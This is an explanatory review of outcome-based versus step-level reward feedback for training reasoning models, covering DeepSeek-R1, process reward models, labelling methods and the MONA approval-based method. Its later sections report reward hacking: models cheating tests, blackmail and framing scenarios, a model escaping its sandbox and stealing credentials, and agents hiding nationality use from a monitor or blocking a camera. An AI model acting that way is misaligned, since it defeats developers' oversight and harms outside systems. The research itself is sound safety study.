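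DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly on tasks outside its training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares general responses with those of another model, it won only 24.7% of the time. DeepSeek then trained a new version that first imitated a few thousand readable examples. This version scored 71.7% on an instruction-following test, up from 46.6%, but its AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%. After further rounds of outcome feedback and imitation, the final DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and won 87.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The additional training mainly made the model more usable, since its AIME score was less than two points higher than with outcome feedback alone.

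### Why sampling helps if it adds no information

Everything the verifier uses is already in the list of questions and reference answers before the model makes any attempts, so it is puzzling that making attempts helps so much. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this puzzle mainly for training on human preferences, where people compare pairs of responses. Developers can train the policy directly on these comparisons, or they can train a reward model on them and use it to score the policy's fresh attempts. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model can only lose information about what people prefer and the fresh attempts contain no new human judgements. The paper proves that the two methods lead to the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact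 optimum.

In practice, the two methods performed differently in an experiment on summarisation that used the same starting model, comparisons, optimiser and settings for both. The second method sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the first method's, whether the experiment used a small part of the comparisons or all of them.

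They explain this by the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, a rule that recognises good work is simpler than a rule that produces it. For example, a learner can check a route through a maze by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the route it has to know which way to turn at every junction. If simpler rules take fewer examples to learn, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to find a good reward model but not enough to find a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

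Swamy and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. The gap also appeared when both methods had the same penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so drift in direct training does not seem to be the cause. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, the researchers used only comparisons between summaries from a single model. A round of training on fresh attempts still improved a policy that had already learned directly from those comparisons. Reward models did generalise better to unfamiliar summaries, as others had proposed, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which would make sense if judging is easier to learn than writing.

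The most convincing tests removed the gap in difficulty between writing and judging. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the advantage of fresh attempts shrank to about one point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the right order. A reward model can't compute this without the reference, and a model that has the reference could write it out. Fresh attempts brought no improvement, even though there was still room for it, since further direct training raised the score slightly.

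The explanation could have failed either test, so the tests are better evidence for it than ruling out rival explanations. The researchers accept that other factors may contribute. Their hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough data. The advantage didn't shrink in their experiments, which they attribute to having too few comparisons, so this prediction remains untested. For mathematics with an answer key, the gap should matter at least as much as it does for summaries, since the verifier only has to compare an answer with the key and doesn't need to be learned.

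### Why the data need simple cases

Trial-and-error search also needs scores that depend on what the model did. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves how much this depends on the training questions. In the paper's task, the model sees the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, each chain n points long, and must name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't always do this in one step, but even a single-layer transformer can do it by writing out one point after another. The reward is 1 if the first endpoint the model writes is the right one.

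A model can earn the full reward without taking sensible steps, since even one that mostly walks backwards can eventually reach the right end. The paper nevertheless proves that training leads to the direct route if a fixed share c of the questions start within a few steps of the end. After training time of order n²/(cε²), each step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even on questions harder than any in training. If every question starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until the training time is exponential in n.

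The reason is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step. Starting 3 steps from the end, a model that otherwise walks forward avoids jumping 73% of the time, so walking forward clearly improves its chance of being right. Starting 100 steps away, it avoids jumping only about 0.003% of the time, so it is right about half the time whichever way it tends to walk. A group of attempts would then contain both successes and failures, and GRPO would compute large advantages, but these would be almost entirely noise.

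The proof assumes a single-layer transformer with simplified attention, exact gradients and a slight initial preference for walking forward. It therefore shows that outcome feedback can strengthen a weak tendency, but doesn't cover models that start without one. It also excludes training questions of intermediate difficulty, though these did no harm in experiments.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it included no problems as hard as those in the test. Simple problems still helped when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems,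 but training only on very simple problems failed.

### Tasks without a single checkable answer

One objection to outcome feedback is that few tasks have answers a program can check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts mathematics and code, where right and wrong are clear, with matching readers' preferences, which is subjective. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was hard to determine, although a program can check proofs written in a formal language. Developers have extended outcome feedback to other tasks in several ways, but each loses some of the reliability or freedom that makes it attractive.

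Tests are the closest substitute for checking against an exact answer. Many different programs can solve the same problem, and tests accept any that behaves correctly on the chosen inputs. To obtain tests for 7,655 competition problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect ones. A program can still pass every test and fail on an untested input. Tests can also be slow to run. Guo and colleagues say long evaluation times kept them from using outcome feedback extensively on software engineering, where DeepSeek-R1 improved little on its predecessor.

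A rubric is a checklist that another model uses to mark each response. For a contract, the items might be that the draft names both parties, states the price and explains how either side can end the agreement. Rubrics make it possible to score almost any kind of writing, but the score depends on the judge's opinion. The judge can misread a clause, and a draft can satisfy every item and still be a bad contract. DeepSeek's supplement reports that model judges were reliable when comparing a short answer with a known correct one, but much less suitable for long or open-ended writing. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the developers used learned preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in those rewards.

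Likelihood-based rewards need only a reference answer. The model writes a chain of thought, and the reward depends on the probability it then gives the reference answer. In the pens problem, a logarithmic reward would be log 0.95 = −0.05 if the model gave "29" a probability of 0.95, and −0.92 if it gave 0.4. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on 3-billion-parameter models. On MATH, a Qwen model scored 56.8% with the logarithmic reward and 55.9% with the ordinary one when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled its answers, it scored 44.2% with the logarithmic reward and 55.4% with the ordinary one.

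For long answers, the reward needs to use the logarithm of the answer's probability. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so a reward based on the plain probability is practically zero for every chain of thought. The logarithm is −44.6, and a chain of thought that raises each token's probability to 0.81 increases it to −42.1. But on written proofs, the logarithmic reward only matched imitation, and the Qwen model's chain of thought shrank from about 226 tokens to 5. Training had in effect become imitation of the reference answers. Penalties for short reasoning prevented this collapse but made the results worse. The collapse may not be inevitable, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a related reward beat imitation on long answers after roughly ten times as much training.

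A likelihood-based reward also loses much of outcome feedback's appeal. A chain of thought that leads to a valid proof different from the reference gets little reward, because it doesn't make the reference proof more probable.

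## The case for step-level feedback

The main argument for step-level feedback is that knowing where a mistake occurred is much more useful to a learner than knowing only that there was one. Suppose a model fails 95% of its attempts at a hard problem, and each attempt has ten steps. Learning that another attempt failed provides only log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits of information, because failure was almost certain. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, learning its location provides another log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues likewise observe that another negative label adds little when most attempts at a problem contain an error.

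Step-level feedback can also catch faulty steps that lead to a right answer, which outcome feedback would reward. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics check solutions written by 12 open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 18.8% on MATH. On two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the figures were 32.2% and 51.8%.

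### OpenAI's 2023 study

The best-known evidence for step labels comes from Lightman and colleagues, who released their 800,000 human labels as a public dataset, PRM800K. Before the main phase, each labeller had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

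In that main phase, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. Later steps are hard to judge, because they may apply valid rules to a wrong number. Stopping early also keeps labelling costs down, because without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

The researchers trained a process reward model, based on GPT-4, on these labels. The model then chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and was right 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, the process model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

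The two models had learned from different solutions, however, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison on a smaller scale. They used the large process model in place of human labellers and trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions. One set learned from step labels, another learned only whether the large model had found a mistake anywhere, and the last learned only whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model supplied both the step labels and the overall verdicts, so the gap between those two results shows the value of locating the mistake. The overall verdicts worked better than answer checks, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

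"Let's Verify Step by Step" also found that the choice of solutions to label matters. An obvious error teaches a reward model little, so labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In the small-scale experiments, labelling solutions selected this way, a method called active learning, was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. Retraining the selecting model along the way was unstable and brought no further gain.

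*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the study, calls the result a "negative alignment tax". Safer methods often perform somewhat worse, but here the method OpenAI considered safer performed better. The announcement adds that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

The study tested step-level feedback only for choosing among finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that both signals gave similar final accuracy on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the small number of step labels in that comparison. Outcome feedback has since produced scores well above the 2023 result. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 95.9% on a 500-problem MATH benchmark with single attempts. Its base model was newer, so the result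 does not establish which signal is better, but it shows that a model can become very good at competition mathematics without step labels.

### Where step labels come from

People give the most trustworthy labels, but they are expensive and disagree about hard problems. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had up to five annotators label each solution, with reference solutions to consult. They still had to discard about 30% of the labeled solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

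*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labeller with Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. In the pens problem, suppose the model continues eight times from "3 × 12 = 36" and six continuations end in 29. The soft label for the step is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. If all eight continuations from "36 − 7 = 28" end in 28, both labels are 0.

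These labels measure the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is correct. A continuation can succeed despite a mistake by correcting it or by making another that cancels it. If 10% of continuations from a wrong step succeed, the step wrongly gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. More sampling can therefore make hard labels worse. Wang and colleagues compared such labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. The opposite error becomes common on difficult problems. If only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight fail 66% of the time and the step gets a 0.

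Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search. If no continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the first mistake is probably in the first half, and the search continues there. For a solution of 16 steps, this takes about 4 rounds of sampling instead of 16. *SCAN* (2025) addresses the noise in the labels with training methods designed for it.

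Step rewards improved a policy even when the labels were noisy. Wang and colleagues used step rewards to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. When a learned outcome reward model gave the scores instead, accuracy reached 31.3%.

The chance of success after a step also depends on everything before it. A careless step that lowers a promising attempt's chance from 90% to 85% still scores 0.85, while a good step that raises a poor attempt's chance from 30% to 50% scores only 0.50. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change in that chance, which is −0.05 for the careless step and +0.20 for the good one.

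They measure this progress with a separate model, called the prover, because measuring it with the policy itself leads to the same update as outcome feedback. The prover must be moderately strong. A simple way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy K tries and count any success, which raises the chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a mistake lowers p from 0.3 to 0.1. With 4 tries, the prover's chance falls from 0.76 to 0.34, a clearer signal than the original drop. With 32 tries, it falls only from about 1 to 0.97, so the mistake is hard to detect. A very weak prover also barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones, because it fails from nearly all of them.

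In experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised final accuracy by about 7 percentage points and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier automated step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only one or two points. But progress rewards are noisy, because each is the difference between two noisy estimates. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 25 points, which is larger than the effect of most steps. To deal with this, Setlur and colleagues train a model on many such estimates and use its predictions as rewards.

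A language model can also judge each step directly, without an answer key. Such judges tend to be too lenient. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct approved 90.9% of the flawless solutions to Omni-MATH problems but located the first mistake in only 36.6% of the flawed ones.

A program can check steps that follow exact rules. A calculator detects the error in "36 − 7 = 28" every time with very little computation, and a proof checker does the same for invalid steps in a formal proof. But a calculator also accepts "3 × 7 = 21", which is correct but doesn't help solve the problem, and it can't assess a sentence explaining why to subtract the returned pens. Looser rules can be applied to more steps but are wrong more often. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that approves a step if its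 numbers match those of a step in a reference solution. The rule was right 75% of the time, compared with 85% for Monte Carlo labels, and it necessarily rejects many correct steps that belong to a different method.

### Which labels teach a model to find mistakes

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, and for each one a judge has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions:

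$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The lenient judge on Omni-MATH has a = 36.6% and b = 90.9%, which gives an F1 of 52.2%. A judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. Monte Carlo labels on 860,000 samples gave an average F1 of 40.1, and a language model's judgments of the same samples gave 46.5. Human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third as many samples. The human labels covered only MATH problems, yet their advantage over Monte Carlo labels was largest on the harder Olympiad problems.

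The ranking reversed when the trained models had to choose the best of eight solutions. Monte Carlo labels led to 65.9% accuracy, the language model's judgments to 65.3% and human labels to 64.9%, all slightly below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. The differences are small, but Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to the test, which counts any right answer as a success and so doesn't penalise a reward model for approving solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The 2023 OpenAI results were scored the same way, so they are weak evidence that a reward model can recognise sound reasoning.

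Step-level feedback catches faulty steps behind a right answer only if the judge is accurate enough. On 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind, a model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the mistake in 1.2% of cases, and one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%. Some process reward models had in effect become outcome reward models. Four of those that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

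Their remedy was to keep only solutions for which two imperfect sources, the Monte Carlo labels and a language model, agreed on where the first mistake was. In one test, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest matched the results of training on all the language model's judgments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger dataset filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and located the mistake in 56% of the lucky Omni-MATH solutions.

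### Judges trained without step labels

Fan, Cong and colleagues showed in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that outcome feedback can train a step-level judge. In their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), the judge reads a solution, writes a chain of thought, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. A judge that checks the steps carefully reaches the right verdict more often, so training reinforces careful checking.

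Fan and colleagues support this idea with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much the judge's written reasoning (Z) reveals about which steps are correct (Y), beyond what its initial reading of the solution (R) reveals. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the true verdict D after that initial reading. P_e is the judge's error rate, which H_b converts into bits. The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the correct step labels are known.

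Suppose half the solutions are correct, the initial reading gives no information about which ones, and the step labels determine the verdict. A judge that is right 90% of the time must then write reasoning that contains at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps. Locating a mistake among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the judge will find the mistake.

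In practice it usually did. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 60.3 to 85.2. Much larger commercial models, asked to judge without special training, scored 79.4 (GPT-5.4-Instruct) and 79.3 (Claude-4.7-Opus), though OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. The improvement depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a related model output labels without reasoning first, training raised its score by less than one point.

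Better detection of mistakes raised accuracy in choosing among eight solutions only from 72.8% to 73.3%. TIPS also helped less on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several turns. There, the same 4-billion-parameter judge identified the first wrong action in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no wrong step to find. A judge may also learn shortcuts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct steadily improved at overall verdicts, but its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined.

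In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also do without answer labels. To score a possible location for the first mistake, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected step, then add up the log probabilities that a language model assigns to these signs. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to a plus after "3 × 12 = 36" and 0.8 to a minus after "36 − 7 = 28". The score for a first mistake in the second step is log 0.95 + log 0.8 = −0.27. The score for no mistake is log 0.95 + log 0.2 = −1.66, and the score for a mistake in the first step is log 0.05 = −3.00, so the second step is the most plausible location.

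The researchers score about 13 solutions together, because language models often judge more reliably when they can compare cases. They train a process reward model to choose the locations with the highest joint score. This score can be misleadingly high when every solution gets the same label, such as "no mistake", so they penalise batches in which too many solutions share a label. The resulting model beat the method that scores solutions one at a time by 8 to 13 points on each part of ProcessBench.

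| Judge | Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, Zhang and colleagues | Monte Carlo | 40.1 |
| 7B model, Zhang and colleagues | Language model's judgments | 46.5 |
| 14B model, Gadetsky and colleagues | None | about 48 |
| 7B model, Zhang and colleagues | Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| 7B model, Zhang and colleagues | Monte Carlo and language model in agreement | 73.5 |
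| 4B model, Fan and colleagues | Right or wrong verdicts on whole solutions | 85.2 |

The judges differ in their base models and in how much they write before deciding, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes from its own comparison that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. The TIPS result is a strong counterexample, at least for judges that already reason fairly well in writing before training.

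### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, lists the company's reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer also needs retraining and "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy learns to score well without doing the task well.

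The cost of labels is now much less of an obstacle. TIPS needs only a few thousand verdicts on whole solutions, and Gadetsky and colleagues trained their unsupervised model in about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs. The high ProcessBench scores show that models can judge intermediate steps in mathematics fairly well, though the agent results suggest that this is harder outside mathematics.

Researchers have only partly solved the problem of defining a step. Line breaks are a poor guide, because some models put a break after every phrase and others write long paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the ProcessBench solutions into logically complete steps, and *StepWiser* (2025) divides reasoning into coherent chunks and trains a judge on labels derived from checked final answers. But a reasoning model may test an approach, abandon it when it fails and start again. A judge that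 looks for the first wrong step would penalise this useful attempt as if it had made the whole solution wrong.

The most serious objection to step-level feedback remains that models can exploit it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there, they got a policy that only rephrased the question. The prover could solve the problem from almost any starting point, so even restating the question earned a high score.

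Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised scorer with one trained on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same base model and solutions. When the supervised scorer was the only source of reward, Qwen2.5-7B began to give empty or nonsensical replies after about 30 training iterations. With the unsupervised scorer, the model didn't fail until about the 100th iteration, when it began to write one sensible step and stop. The training method based each attempt's reward on roughly its worst step, so an attempt with fewer steps had fewer chances of a low score.

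Two models specialised in mathematics completed training with the unsupervised scorer and showed no sign of exploiting it. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% after training on final answers. Training with the supervised scorer failed for both models, within 50 iterations for the larger one, and adding an answer check on 10% of the problems didn't reliably prevent this. Human labels therefore don't prevent reward hacking, though it doesn't happen in every run.

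Some experimental evidence also supports the need for retraining. Before reinforcement learning, using the *Math-Shepherd* scorer to choose solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After the policy had improved by training on such scores, the scorer's choices were 41.1% accurate and the majority vote's were 42.3% accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the scorer was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy.

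## The safety case for approving steps instead of rewarding results

The term "process supervision" covers two ideas. One is to use step scores to reach good results faster. With Monte Carlo labels and progress rewards, for example, results still determine what the model learns. The other is to reward a step only because an overseer approves of it in advance. If the step later leads to an excellent result, the model gets no extra reward.

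Suppose the model solving the pens problem can also edit files, and its first step changes the answer key to accept any number. Every continuation then passes the check, so the step gets a perfect Monte Carlo label. An overseer who reads the step before it takes effect would reject it. Approval depends on the overseer understanding the step, but not on the result being trustworthy.

### Tasks whose results are missing or misleading

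Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun make the general case for approving steps instead of rewarding results in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought was a research organisation building an AI assistant for researchers. Their first argument concerns tasks whose results arrive late or never. Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast of a vaccine's effects until thirty years have passed, while a video site can measure within minutes whether a clip kept someone watching. AI systems trained on results would therefore improve at holding attention sooner than at forecasting or policy.

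People often trust work because they understand how someone did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. To train an AI system on the same basis, developers would have to split a long task into short ones that people can demonstrate or judge. If the long task is to work out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, the short ones include finding studies, checking whether each study assigned its participants at random, and discarding the weak studies.

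The second argument is that any measured result is only a stand-in for what people want. A business adviser trained on returns learns to do whatever raises the recorded returns. If a capable system can raise them more easily by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by giving good advice, Ought expects it to do so eventually. An adviser trained on process would learn to suggest actions that look good to a careful supervisor before they are taken.

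Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the history of machine learning favors training on outcomes. Early vision and language systems had separate parts with understandable roles, and systems trained as a whole on final results replaced them. They also expect a shift to outcome-based training to be hard to reverse, because the parts lose their separate meanings once developers tune them all to one overall measure. In 2022 they thought either step-level or outcome feedback might win. Outcome feedback, which they feared, has since gained ground through its success in reasoning models.

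### How models exploit rewards for results

Models trained on results do learn to exploit them, and in recent experiments the habit spread beyond the training tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave an open 70-billion-parameter model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. They also gave it hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training.

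The researchers then tested for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system for monitoring the model. In another, it could frame a colleague so that the board would expand the model's own trading programme. Misalignment rose along with cheating, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

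Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the spread. The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The harm evidently depends on how the model interprets cheating as well as on the reward. However, Jose and Stastny note that another group found no benefit from such prompts in the models it tested. They also tried to teach the model the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents, but this made misalignment worse. The model described reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

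Impossible tests with hints are an artificial setting. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal practice by training a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Because the researchers chose environments with known weaknesses, the experiment is better evidence of what careless training could produce than of what typical training does.

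The same model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task at hand. Ordinary behavioural tests would therefore have missed the problem. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its checks before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible contributor to such incidents. Anthropic is fixing or removing environments that reward misbehaviour, but expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

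Repairing faulty rewards one at a time may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study using simple grid worlds, found that reinforcement learning did not correct such failures and attributed them to capable models pursuing imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that models can now reason about how they are evaluated. If developers can't count on noticing the cheating, it makes sense to look for training that gives the model less incentive to cheat.

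### Approval before the result

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed agents directed by approval in 2014. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, later put forward a version of process supervision that he credited mainly to Christiano. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, describes an AI that thinks in a closed environment, without internet access or people to influence, and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. In a small share of cases, overseers pause the system and judge the proposal without carrying it out. Training uses their judgment to reinforce or discourage only what the AI did since its previous step. The rest of the time, the AI can carry out its proposals without waiting for a person.

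Karnofsky wanted to avoid accidentally training an AI to seek power. An AI might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, which would help it do better at its task and get a higher reward. Repeated many times, this would train it to seek power more boldly and more discreetly. The cycle can't start if the AI is never trained on the consequences of real actions.

This version doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's thinking, so the AI could think in private for five hours before proposing the email. Stuhlmüller and Byun, by contrast, want to limit the hidden computation between the steps that people can inspect.

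Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and expected future rewards. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the best action at step i is

$$\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

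Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, r is the reward, and 𝔼 is an average over the ways the attempt might continue. MONA removes the sum over later steps and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer at the time. Unlike *DeepSeekMath*, MONA leaves the scores of later steps out of a token's weight.

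In an invented example, an agent writes tests for a program, earning up to 0.1 for their correctness, and then writes the program, earning up to 1 for passing them. Thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.08 for correctness, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, which is 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains that step only on the reward for correctness, which is 0.08 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

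Approval can come from a person, another model, a prediction market or a long research project, and the agent may explain why its action is a good idea. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues say this requirement excludes several automatic ways of producing step rewards, including Monte Carlo labels.

An agent trained with MONA can do better than one that copies the overseer. Suppose approval accurately measures how well an expert would do if they took over after each action. The agent can always choose what the expert would have chosen, and sometimes another action leads to a better position. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if training finds the best-scoring action at every step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The proof doesn't show how to obtain approval that accurate.

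The method addresses only multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. An agent can still cheat within a single step, for instance by flattering a user who rates its replies. In *MONA*, a blog post on the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that this is still progress because an agent has fewer ways to undermine its evaluation in a single step, and developers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage.

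### What the tests showed

In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, so any difference between them came from whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

The coding test resembled the invented example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem, and another copy of Gemini rated them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Over ten runs, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than those trained with MONA, but they wrote easy tests, and their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already wrote code too well for training to improve it much. They suspect that this instruction affected what the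 model tried during training.

In the second test, the model decided on synthetic loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was right almost every time, which was only possible if it used nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Changing only the nationality in the original applications made its performance fall sharply. The model trained with MONA was right about 70% of the time, and changing the nationality had little effect.

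Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. The loan test is weak evidence of this, because the researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident and got much the same result.

The third test used a small grid world to study longer plans. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent can get both boxes into the hole and nearly double its score. An agent trained on one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box as intended. Agents trained over longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with very noisy approval, they could find a horizon at which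 the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

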